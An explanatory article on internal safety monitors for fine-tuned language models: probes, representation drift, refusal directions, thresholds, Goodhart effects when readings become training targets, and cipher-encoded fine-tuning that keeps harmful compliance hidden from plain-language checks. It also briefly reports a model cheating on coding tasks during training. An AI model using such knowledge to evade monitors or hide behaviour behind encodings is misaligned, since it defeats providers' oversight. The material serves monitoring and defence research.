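# Internal safety monitors during fine-tuning: how they miss harm, and what happens when they become training constraints

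## Fine-tuning, internal safety readings and Goodhart's law

An internal monitor is a safety check that examines the numbers inside a language model (its hidden states or weights) instead of the text the model writes. Such monitors can be used to check whether further training has damaged a model's safety, for example whether a chatbot that used to refuse to help with a burglary still refuses. This takes little compute or labor because the model doesn't have to generate answers and nobody has to grade them. But a model can become harmful while its internal readings stay normal. This can happen because the monitor measures the wrong thing or because the training itself rewards normal readings.

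Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. A law firm might fine-tune a general chat model on its own contracts so that the model drafts in the firm's style. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of hardware, so developers often train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds a correction:

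$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that training adjusts, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 correction, in which $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, needs about 131,000. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, reports a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. A small adapter can still change a model considerably. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold.

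In a fine-tuning service, a provider trains its own model on a customer's data and hosts the result. Adapters suit this arrangement because one server can hold a single copy of the original model and many customers' adapters. Thinking Machines offers something similar for open models through Tinker, which became generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It has turned away organisations new to fine-tuning since May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027, though their fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models. The provider of a fine-tuning service controls the training and can read every hidden state, but does not choose the data.

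### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training easily undoes this, most directly when it uses harmful examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even ordinary, widely used datasets with nothing harmful in them weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 benign examples. Harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing) rose from close to zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%.

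Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on benign data weakens refusals. One popular explanation is that a few unusual examples pull the weights in a direction that conflicts with the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the most conflicting examples, the least conflicting examples and a random selection. All three broke refusals to a comparable degree, so conflict may be enough to cause the damage but isn't necessary for it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys other proposals, including that the damage depends on how similar the fine-tuning data is to the original safety data, or that training on a new task moves the model out of a "safe basin" of weight settings. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) develops a similar idea mathematically. Early updates may avoid the directions in weight space on which safety depends, but the curvature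 of the training loss then bends the path towards them. In its analysis, the loss of alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen.

Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but that fine-tuning disrupts how that representation leads to a refusal. Three of their observations support this. In the last layer, the sensitivity of the refusal probability to small weight changes rose 11.2-fold after benign fine-tuning, against 1.2-fold for the science questions. When they decoded the intermediate layers into words, a refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but a compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher. A fixed refusal-style opening also cut successful attacks by 50% without changing the weights, which would be odd if the model could no longer tell harmful requests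 from harmless ones. If they are right, a monitor that checks whether the model recognises harm could give a reassuring reading for a model that no longer refuses.

### Three readings

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token at each layer. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and a feed-forward step then adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. The hidden state at the last token of a request can therefore carry information about the whole request.

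In a chat model's input, however, a few template tokens follow the request and mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last of these. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, take readings at the end of the request and at the end of the template, and the two can give different results for the same model. Any internal reading is therefore specific to a layer, a position and a set of inputs.

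Write $h(x)$ for the hidden state that the original model computes for an input $x$ at some chosen layer and position, and $h'(x)$ for the one that the fine-tuned model computes at the same place. Representation drift is the distance between them. A raw distance means little, since typical sizes differ between models and layers, so Cao and colleagues express it as a share of the gap between harmful and harmless requests in the original model:

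$$D(x) = \frac{\lVert h'(x) - h(x) \rVert}{\lVert \mu - \nu \rVert}$$

The vector $\mu$ is the original model's average hidden state over a set of harmful requests, and $\nu$ is its average over harmless ones. A drift of 0 means that the hidden state did not move, and a drift of 1 means that it moved as far as the distance between $\mu$ and $\nu$, in any direction. Because drift does not measure direction, a model that has learned a new writing style may show a large drift and still refuse as before, while even a small drift in certain directions may be enough to change an answer.

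The refusal direction adds what drift leaves out. It is the difference between the two averages,

$$r = \mu - \nu,$$

read just before the model answers. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, describe its role: pushing hidden states along this direction induces refusals, and removing the direction makes the model inclined to comply. To see whether fine-tuning has changed it, they compute a new direction $r'$ from the fine-tuned model's own hidden states and take the cosine of the angle between old and new:

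$$\cos\theta = \frac{r \cdot r'}{\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert r' \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles. In three models that Du and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data, the direction turned gradually, and most sharply during the first pass. They suspected that this turning was one cause of the lost refusals and designed a penalty to limit it. The cosine can also miss changes, because it ignores length. If fine-tuning halves the distance between harmful and harmless requests without turning the line that joins their averages, the cosine is still exactly 1, although the signal that separates the two has shrunk by half.

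A probe is a small classifier that a developer fits to hidden states to detect a property such as harmfulness. The simplest kind is linear. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the score of a hidden state $h$ is

$$z(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from labelled examples, and a score above zero indicates the unwanted property. Non-linear probes pass $h$ through an extra layer first and then apply the same formula. Such probes have left the laboratory: findings by Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini, according to Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.

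After fine-tuning, a developer can keep the original probe frozen or refit it. A frozen probe keeps the $w$ and $b$ fitted to the original model, so it tests whether the old way of reading harmfulness still works. A refit probe uses new values fitted to the fine-tuned model's hidden states, so it tests whether the information is still there in any linearly readable form. Neither can show that the model uses the information when it decides how to answer. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well in base models with no safety training as in the safety-trained models built on them. Much of what a harmfulness probe detects was therefore present before the model learned to refuse.

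### Scores, thresholds and separation

A probe returns a number, and somebody has to decide which numbers should raise an alarm. The threshold is that cut-off. Two further measures describe how well the scores distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones without reference to any cut-off. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Separation, written d′, is the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations:

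$$d' = \frac{m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

When both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, AUROC and the separation $d'$ determine each other through the formula $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Separation is more informative when AUROC is close to its maximum of 1, because AUROC then barely changes as separation increases.

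Suppose a probe's scores average 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the developer sets the threshold at 2. The threshold is two standard deviations from each average, so the monitor catches 97.7% of harmful requests and flags 2.3% of harmless ones. The separation is 4 and the AUROC is 0.998.

Now suppose that fine-tuning lowers every score by 4. Harmful requests now average 0 and harmless ones −4, while the threshold stays at 2, so the monitor catches only 2.3% of harmful requests. The distance between the groups has not changed, so d′ is still 4 and AUROC is still 0.998. Anyone who checked only those two figures would conclude that the monitor still worked. The table compares this case with two others that start from the same probe.

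| What fine-tuning does to the scores | Harmless average | Harmful average | d′ | AUROC | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Lowers all scores by 4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0.998 | 2.3% | almost none |
| Lowers harmful scores by 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.760 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Raises harmless scores by 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.760 | 97.7% | 84.1% |

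The terms for these failures come from a post by researchers at Aether Research, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*. A monitor is evaded when its scores on bad behaviour have fallen so that its old threshold misses that behaviour. It is degraded when it has become worse at telling bad behaviour from good, wherever the threshold is set. Lowering every score by 4 leaves the monitor evaded but not degraded, and moving the threshold to −2 fully restores its accuracy. Lowering only the harmful scores by 3 leaves it both evaded and degraded. The developer can then catch more harmful requests only by flagging more harmless ones. For example, a threshold of 0.5 catches 69% of harmful requests and flags 31% of harmless ones.

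When a monitor's scores for harmless outputs rise, the monitor gets worse even if harmful outputs don't evade it. It still catches nearly all of them, but an alarm becomes much weaker evidence of harm. The Aether researchers saw this when a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training. A strong language-model monitor gave honest solutions higher suspicion scores, and its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which lowered its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810.

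Real model updates shift scores in this way. Shire and Kim took frozen probes whose thresholds flagged about 1% of harmless prompts and applied them after 16 public model updates. In the worst case, scores moved up and the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons. The upward shift caused false alarms rather than missed harm, but by the same arithmetic, a downward shift would cause the probe to miss more harmful prompts.

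Lee and colleagues found a more dangerous pattern after deliberately harmful fine-tuning, in which probes still ranked prompts well but often misclassified them at the old threshold. They trained six models on 100 harmful examples each, then applied frozen probes at several layers, for 72 measurements. AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, which suggests fair to excellent monitoring, but accuracy at the old threshold was 60% or less in 49 of the 72, not much better than chance. Accuracy at that threshold was worse the further the scores had moved. Setting a new threshold with harmless prompts alone helped in many cases but not all, and accuracy afterwards ranged from 45% to 97% across the four models tested. A report that a probe "still works" after fine-tuning is therefore incomplete unless it gives the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use.

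### Goodhart's law

So far nobody has tried to make the readings look good, but in practice developers have an obvious temptation to do so. If drift in the refusal direction goes with lost refusals, a developer can add a training term that penalises the drift. A developer can also train the model to score low on a probe that detects harmfulness. The monitor's reading then becomes a training constraint and is subject to Goodhart's law, an old problem from economics.

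The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, remarked that an observed statistical regularity tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts that Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and each has a counterpart in the monitoring of fine-tuned models.

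Regressional Goodhart occurs because no measure is exact, so selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that raised those scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, if a provider trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best probe score, part of that version's lead will be noise. This effect is unavoidable but usually mild.

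Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimizing a measure pushes a system outside the range where the measure was observed to work. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. A probe also has a limited range, because its weights were learned from the original model's hidden states. If fine-tuning moves the hidden states outside that range, a low score may no longer mean harmlessness.

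Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without affecting the goal it stands for, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. Training can likewise change a probe's score without changing the model's answers, because the score depends on one direction in the hidden state, while the answers depend on much more than that. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The standard example is a story from colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed them. In a fine-tuning service, that party may be a customer who knows or guesses what the provider checks and chooses the training data accordingly.

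In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a measure further stops helping the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur, and that the strong form can apply when they are common enough. Nobody knows the distribution of these errors in advance for a probe inside a network with thousands of dimensions, so which form applies has to be found by experiment. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training soon moved the frozen probes' scores to the harmless side while the unwanted behaviour remained.

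Goodhart's law does not explain every misleading reading, because a reading can mislead even when no one has trained the model to satisfy it. For example, Cao and colleagues' frozen probes read normally at the end of the request in all 138 models that they fine-tuned on benign data, including models that complied with most harmful requests. None of these models had been trained to satisfy the probe. The probe correctly detected whether the request was harmful, but its reading at that position does not show whether the model will refuse. A cosine that misses a shrinking gap, or a threshold that the scores have moved past, can also mislead without any such training.

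The right defence depends on whether the model was trained on the reading. If it wasn't, the developer needs a better reading, taken at another position, at a recalibrated threshold or on other inputs. The developer can find one by comparing candidate readings with harmful compliance across many fine-tuned models. That comparison is no longer reliable once the reading becomes a training constraint, because it was made on models that weren't trained to keep the reading normal. A model trained with a penalty on drift will show little drift whether or not it still refuses harmful requests. Its low reading is evidence that the penalty worked, and evidence about its safety has to come from its answers or from a monitor that was not used in training.

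## What an unconstrained reading shows when refusals weaken

When a fine-tuned chat model refuses fewer harmful requests than before, its hidden states may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may separate them as well as before while the model acts on that distinction less often. The refusal rate can be the same in both cases, but the first requires the model to relearn the distinction, while the second only requires it to act on the distinction again. Cao and colleagues used frozen probes to tell these faults apart in models that had not been trained to keep any reading normal.

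### 138 fine-tuned models

The experiments used eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from five model families. Each model was fine-tuned with LoRA on five benign datasets, three times per dataset with different random seeds, and two of the models were also fully fine-tuned on three of the datasets. Each run lasted 200 steps, with eight examples per step. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general instructions with answers, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

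Two language models then judged the answers to 288 harmful requests, and agreed about 98% of the time on whether an answer complied. Cao and colleagues counted refusals as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 of the 138 models. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in every run and on MedQA in none, while GSM8K weakened them in only one of the eight original models. The dataset did not fully determine the outcome, since harmful compliance differed by up to 26 points between runs that differed only in the seed.

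For every original model, the researchers fitted one linear probe per layer at the last token of the request, and another at the last token of the chat template. They then calculated how much of the original separation remained in the fine-tuned models:

$$R = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

A value of 1 means the probe separates harmful from harmless requests as well as it did before fine-tuning. The figures below are medians over the deeper layers.

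At the request's last token, the probe worked almost as well as it had before fine-tuning. $R$ stayed between 0.97 and 1.13, AUROC never fell below 0.9987, and the old threshold still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly. Harmful compliance in the most compliant model, a version of Ministral-8B trained on Code-Alpaca, had risen from 24.3% to 91.7%. Its $R$ at this position was still 1.03, so a provider who relied on this reading alone would have passed the model.

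The hidden states at the request had nevertheless moved. Median representation drift there was 0.54 in the models with weakened refusals and 0.31 in the others, and drift reached 1.50 in the most extreme case. This movement did not reduce the separation along the direction the probe reads.

At the template's last token, $R$ fell to a median of 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 0.87 in models whose refusals had held. In the weakened models, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests but never flagged a harmless one. The probe still ranked harmful and harmless requests well, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, so a new threshold would recover most of the accuracy. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, some much further than others, while harmless requests had stayed where they were.

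Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement with other probes and other requests. The table gives the median $R$ for each.

| Reading | Request's last token, refusals weakened | Request's last token, refusals held | Template's last token, refusals weakened | Template's last token, refusals held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refit linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
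| Frozen non-linear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen linear probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The refit probe recovers part of the loss at the template's last token. Some of the information therefore remains in a form the old probe cannot read, and some is information that even a new linear probe cannot recover. *RefusalGuard* (2026) draws a related distinction between harmful requests moving away from the region of hidden states linked to refusal and that region changing shape.

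As a control, a second probe tested for a property unrelated to harm, whether a request is longer than average. Fine-tuning trains a model on answers, which start from the template's last token, so it should cause some disturbance there whatever happens to refusals. The length probe did lose separation at that position in every fine-tuned model. The harmfulness probe lost less than the length probe where refusals held and considerably more where they weakened. For each of the eight original models, every version with weakened refusals had a lower $R$ than every version without. The length probe separated the two groups this completely for only two of the eight. General disturbance therefore cannot explain how closely the harmfulness reading follows refusals.

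### Harmfulness and the inclination to refuse

Both positions come after the whole request, so the difference between them must have another source. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) offers an explanation, based on harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the request's last token, the hidden states for answered harmful requests were close to those for refused harmful requests. At the template's last token, they were close to those for answered harmless requests. Hidden states therefore group by whether the request is harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model will refuse at the end of the template.

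Grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states. They calculated a harmfulness direction in the same way as the refusal direction, but at the request's last token. They then asked models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1.

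One reader of their summary on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, so the test may undermine the idea that the refusal direction controls refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction is named for its function, because pushing along it produces the words a model uses to refuse. They left open whether models represent declining as a concept. If the direction works as they describe, a reading at the template's last token indicates how an answer is likely to begin, which is narrower than a judgement about whether to help.

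Cao and colleagues found the same division in their original models, using harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. The probe at the template's last token flagged 47–83% of these, and the probe at the request's last token flagged 1–6%. On genuinely harmful requests from two benchmarks not used to fit the probes, the template probe flagged 97–99% and the request probe only 27–51%. The request probe's reading best survives fine-tuning, but it has a serious weakness, since at its original threshold it missed about half or more of the unfamiliar harmful requests even before fine-tuning.

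The harmfulness reading also appears to persist through some harmful training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found minimal effect on the reading. They propose using it to screen incoming requests, and report that this screen performs about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model built for that purpose. This use is sensible if the provider sets the threshold on varied requests.

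Refusals also return easily, which is further evidence that benign fine-tuning leaves the distinction in place. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0%. After 5,000 benign examples, 50 safety examples were enough. A model that had lost the distinction would presumably need more.

Guo and colleagues also tested causes by copying hidden states between models. They ran the same harmful request through the original and the fine-tuned model, then replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state just before the answer with the original's. Doing this at the final layer restored 96.9% of the original margin of refusal words over compliance words. A figure near 100% was to be expected, because the final layer's hidden state almost completely determines the next token. The effect also grew with depth,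 which is more informative because it suggests that later layers of the fine-tuned model can undo a repair made earlier. In Cao and colleagues' models, however, the readings with and without weakened refusals began to diverge before the final layer, at between 30% and 69% of the model's depth.

Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position. The drop in separation at the template's last token may cause the loss of refusals or only accompany it.

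### An early sign, within one model

A reading that predicts harmful compliance can be useful to a provider even if it doesn't cause that compliance. Across all 138 models, the rank correlation between the rise in harmful compliance and $R$ at the template's last token was −0.87, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Within single models, it ranged from −0.69 to −0.93.

The relation also holds for individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, readings were taken at the template's last token. The median was 0.39 for harmful requests that fine-tuned models answered and 0.62 for those they refused. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on Alpaca, a request for tools to collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. A request about stealing personal information stayed near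 1, and the model refused. A third request, about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria, fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still refused, so a low reading indicates only a tendency to answer. The original model's scores did not predict well which requests the fine-tuned models would answer, so a provider cannot find the vulnerable requests by looking for borderline ones before training.

Cao and colleagues examined 40 of the LoRA runs at several points during training. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median $R$ at the template's last token was 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps and 0.45 at the end. About nine-tenths of the drop in $R$ had therefore occurred by step 25, when harmful compliance had risen by 9 points out of an eventual 22. In the runs where refusals did not weaken, $R$ was 0.84 at that step. In seven of the eight models, $R$ at step 25 was already lower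 in every run that ended with weakened refusals than in any run that did not. Du and colleagues likewise found that the refusal direction turned most sharply early in training.

A provider could use this to stop a job early, but the evidence for doing so is weaker than it looks from those numbers. Compliance had already begun to rise at step 25, so testing the model's answers would have caught some of the same runs, though it would have used more resources. The researchers also sorted the runs by their known outcomes instead of fixing a cut-off in advance and trying it on new runs, so the rates of misses and false alarms are unknown.

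Any such cut-off would have to be specific to the model. Suppose a provider raised an alarm whenever $R$ fell below 0.55. All nine versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusals would not trigger it, because their values lay between 0.57 and 0.76. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B would trigger it, with values of 0.42 to 0.50, although their harmful compliance had risen by no more than 8 points. A provider can use the reading to rank several fine-tuned versions of one model, but to set an alarm threshold it would first have to fine-tune that model many times and measure harmful compliance in each version.

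Part of the near-perfect separation arises because Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different collections. Length was not the reason, because pairs matched for word count gave the same results. On requests from other sources, the AUROC at the request's last token was lower, between 0.83 and 0.96 against ordinary requests, even in the original models. Fine-tuning reduced the separation somewhat further, but the contrast between the two positions remained.

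The experiments covered supervised fine-tuning on English data. Models that reason before answering are also harder to compare before and after fine-tuning. One almost stopped reasoning when the researchers fine-tuned it on the general instruction datasets, so they could not attribute a change in its compliance to a change in refusal alone.

### Movement of the weights

Hidden states depend on the requests that a provider chooses to run, whereas the weights can be read without any requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* follows the weights during benign fine-tuning. Its researchers first built reference directions for each model. A danger direction is the change in the weights produced by fine-tuning on 3,000 unsafe examples, and the safety direction is the change produced by training the model to prefer safe answers. They then measured how far benign fine-tuning had carried the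 weights along each direction:

$$p(t) = \frac{(\theta_t - \theta_0) \cdot V}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_t$ for the weights after $t$ training steps, and $V$ for the reference direction.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly steadily raised $p$ along the danger directions and left it near zero along the safety direction. A separate model scored the safety of the answers, and its scores fell steadily, but not in proportion to $p$. While $p$ rose from 0 to about 6, the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. It then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly by then. The same amount of movement can therefore do little damage at one stage of training and a great deal at another. This makes $p$ hard to read as a measure of harm, though it may still give a warning while the answers look mostly normal.

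The pattern recurred in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, with $p$ rising as safety fell. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything that grows during training will correlate with anything that declines. Both datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, usually weaken refusals. The study has no runs like Cao and colleagues' on MedQA, where training changed the model without weakening refusals. The danger directions also came from the same kind of supervised training as the benign runs, while the safety direction came from a different kind, so the training method may explain part of the alignment.

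When the researchers added more and more of a danger direction to the original weights, the safety score fell in all three models, so movement along that direction is enough to cause damage. To show that it caused the damage in benign fine-tuning, they would have to remove that component from the fine-tuned weights and see whether refusals came back, and they did not report such a test.

Their evidence on prediction is better. They scored each benign training example by how strongly one training step on it would push the weights in a danger direction relative to the safety direction. They then trained separate models on five sets of 1,000 examples, from the highest-scoring to the lowest. In 10 of 12 settings, harmful compliance fell with each successive set. For Qwen3-8B on Dolly, it was 71.3% after training on the highest-scoring set and 2.6% after the lowest. Scores computed on Qwen3-8B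 also correctly predicted the order of results for a version four times larger.

This is a real forecast, because the scores were available before the models were trained on each set. But the result somewhat overstates how well the scores predict. They depend on the checkpoint used to compute them, and in three of the 12 settings the researchers did not use their first choice of checkpoint because its scores did not predict consistently. A simpler method, which uses an existing model to rate each example's safety, produced an average gap of 44 points between the riskiest and safest sets, compared with 50 for the scores, though it rarely ranked the sets in between correctly. It may be enough for a provider that only wants to remove the worst examples.

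### When the training data include refusals

The correlations so far come from fine-tuning on customer-style data alone. Providers often mix in safety examples, which can change what a reading means. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row (writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions), with 500 safety examples added to each. In one version the models learned to give the refusals and helpful answers in those examples, while in another they learned only to match the original model's output scores on the same examples.

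Training Mistral on the answers themselves lowered its harmful compliance by an average of 51.1 points from the original model's level. It also made the model far too cautious, raising its refusal rate on a set of harmless requests that look harmful by 53.4 points. Training it to reproduce the original outputs changed both rates by only about 5 points and kept the refusal direction closer to the original. The model whose refusal direction had turned further therefore complied with fewer harmful requests, the opposite of what a provider would infer from the cosine.

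On Llama, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed each model's own refusal direction from its hidden states to test whether refusals depended on it. After training on the refusals, most refusals survived the removal, so a single direction at one layer no longer accounted for the behaviour. They conclude that preserving the original refusal direction is not a reliable proxy for safe behaviour. They measured the angle of that direction and did not apply Cao and colleagues' frozen probe. The probe might do better, but a provider that adds refusals to its customers' data would have to test it on models trained the same way.

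## Fine-tuning data whose harmful content is encoded

A model weakened by benign fine-tuning answers harmful requests written in plain language, so a provider can detect the damage by testing it with such requests. Encoded fine-tuning can defeat that check. The customer encodes the harmful content in the training data so that each example looks innocuous, and the resulting model still refuses harmful requests in plain English, complying only when they are encoded the same way. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that such fine-tuning has passed data screening, standard safety tests and output filters.

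### Why plain requests give normal readings

A provider calculates representation drift, the refusal direction and probe scores from the hidden states $h'(x)$ that the fine-tuned model computes for some set of test inputs $x$. These inputs are usually plain requests. If fine-tuning has left the hidden states for such requests roughly where they were,

$$h'(x) \approx h(x) \quad \text{for every plain request } x,$$

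then drift is close to 0, the cosine between the old and new refusal directions is close to 1, and a frozen probe gives its old scores. All of this holds whatever the model does with encoded requests.

Adding a few encoded requests to the test set helps little if the provider looks only at average drift. Suppose drift is 0.3 on plain requests and 1.5 on encoded ones. If 1% of the test requests are encoded, average drift is 0.312, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. The provider has to report drift separately for the two groups to see the difference.

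Fine-tuning changes hidden states even where behaviour stays the same, so a more realistic test is whether the harmful model's readings differ from those of a benign model with similar training. The closest evidence comes from backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. An encoding works much like a trigger. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that, on ordinary prompts, the hidden states of backdoored models differed from the original model's only 1.04 to 1.20 times as much as those of benign comparison models did. Standard alignment benchmarks did not distinguish the two groups. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) found that the weight changes in a covertly corrupted model were nearly the same in size and pattern as those in a benign control. Neither study used encoded harmful data, so they support the argument only by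 analogy.

This kind of behaviour can arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that pick up a trigger incidentally from their training data and misbehave only in certain contexts. So even a provider that trusts its customers has reason to test models on inputs that resemble the training data.

The original model is a poor baseline for measuring drift in hidden states on encoded requests, because it cannot understand the encoding. Drift may be large in any model that has learned to read the new format, whether or not that model is harmful. To find out whether the model has become harmful, the provider needs both harmful and harmless requests in that format. The provider does have the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent receives this data so that it can test the model with suitable prompts.

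### CIFR

Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, built the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR) to compare defences. They treat the provider's task as an optimisation problem with a constraint. An attacker can upload any dataset and choose settings such as the learning rate, and the provider must catch as many harmful requests as it can without spoiling the service for legitimate customers. A simple version is to choose the monitor $m$ that solves

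$$\max_m \; \text{TPR}(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FPR}(m) \le \alpha,$$

where TPR is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, FPR is the share of harmless requests that it flags, and $\alpha$ is the highest false-positive rate that the provider will accept.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on each dataset. They trained six benign versions on general conversation, protein science or a stronger model's answers, and 57 more on a single academic subject each. They also trained seven harmful versions, each on a different encoding, and dropped two other encodings because the model could not produce harmful answers in them. Smaller models also reasoned poorly in encoded text, and the gap between reasoning in encoded and plain text narrowed as models grew, so the problem probably gets worse as models become more capable.

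Youstra and colleagues' monitor is a linear probe that reads the last token's hidden state at a middle layer. They fitted one probe to eight fine-tuned models, four trained on benign data and four on encoded data, then applied it without refitting to models trained on other data. It therefore needs no labelled examples from each new model. They consider the mixture of models essential to the probe's success on unfamiliar encodings.

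The table compares the probe with three alternatives by the share of harmful encoded requests each one caught. The first was an outside model, a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which read the text with instructions to look for encoded messages. The second was the fine-tuned model itself, with similar instructions. The third was OpenAI's moderation classifier, a standard content filter.

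| Monitor | Four encodings from the probe's training | Unseen encoding A, familiar family | Unseen encoding B, familiar family | Unseen encoding C, new family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 87.4–99.9% | 99.7% | 88.5% | 99.7% |
| Outside model | 45.8–100% | 100% | 80.7% | 100% |
| Moderation classifier | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

Youstra and colleagues report that the probe's detection rate is over 99%, which matches its average across all seven encodings (99.4%). Its average on the three unseen encodings is 98.5%. Both language-model monitors beat the probe on encodings A and C, but the probe's worst result was better than theirs, at 96.8% against 87.4% for self-judgement and 45.8% for the outside model. The worst result matters most because the attacker chooses the encoding. The outside model did worst on the two encodings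 whose text still reads as natural English, though a current model might do better. Self-judgement has a deeper flaw, since the attacker's data could also teach the model to misjudge.

The false-positive rates are less clear. Youstra and colleagues plot them for a range of thresholds, across which the probe does better than the other monitors, and describe the probe's rates as "low to moderate". On the benign fine-tuned models, the probe classified at least 99.6% of test prompts correctly, while self-judgement fell as low as 86.0% and the outside model as low as 83.0%. But those test sets include plain-text harmful requests as well as harmless ones, so these accuracies don't give the false-positive rates.

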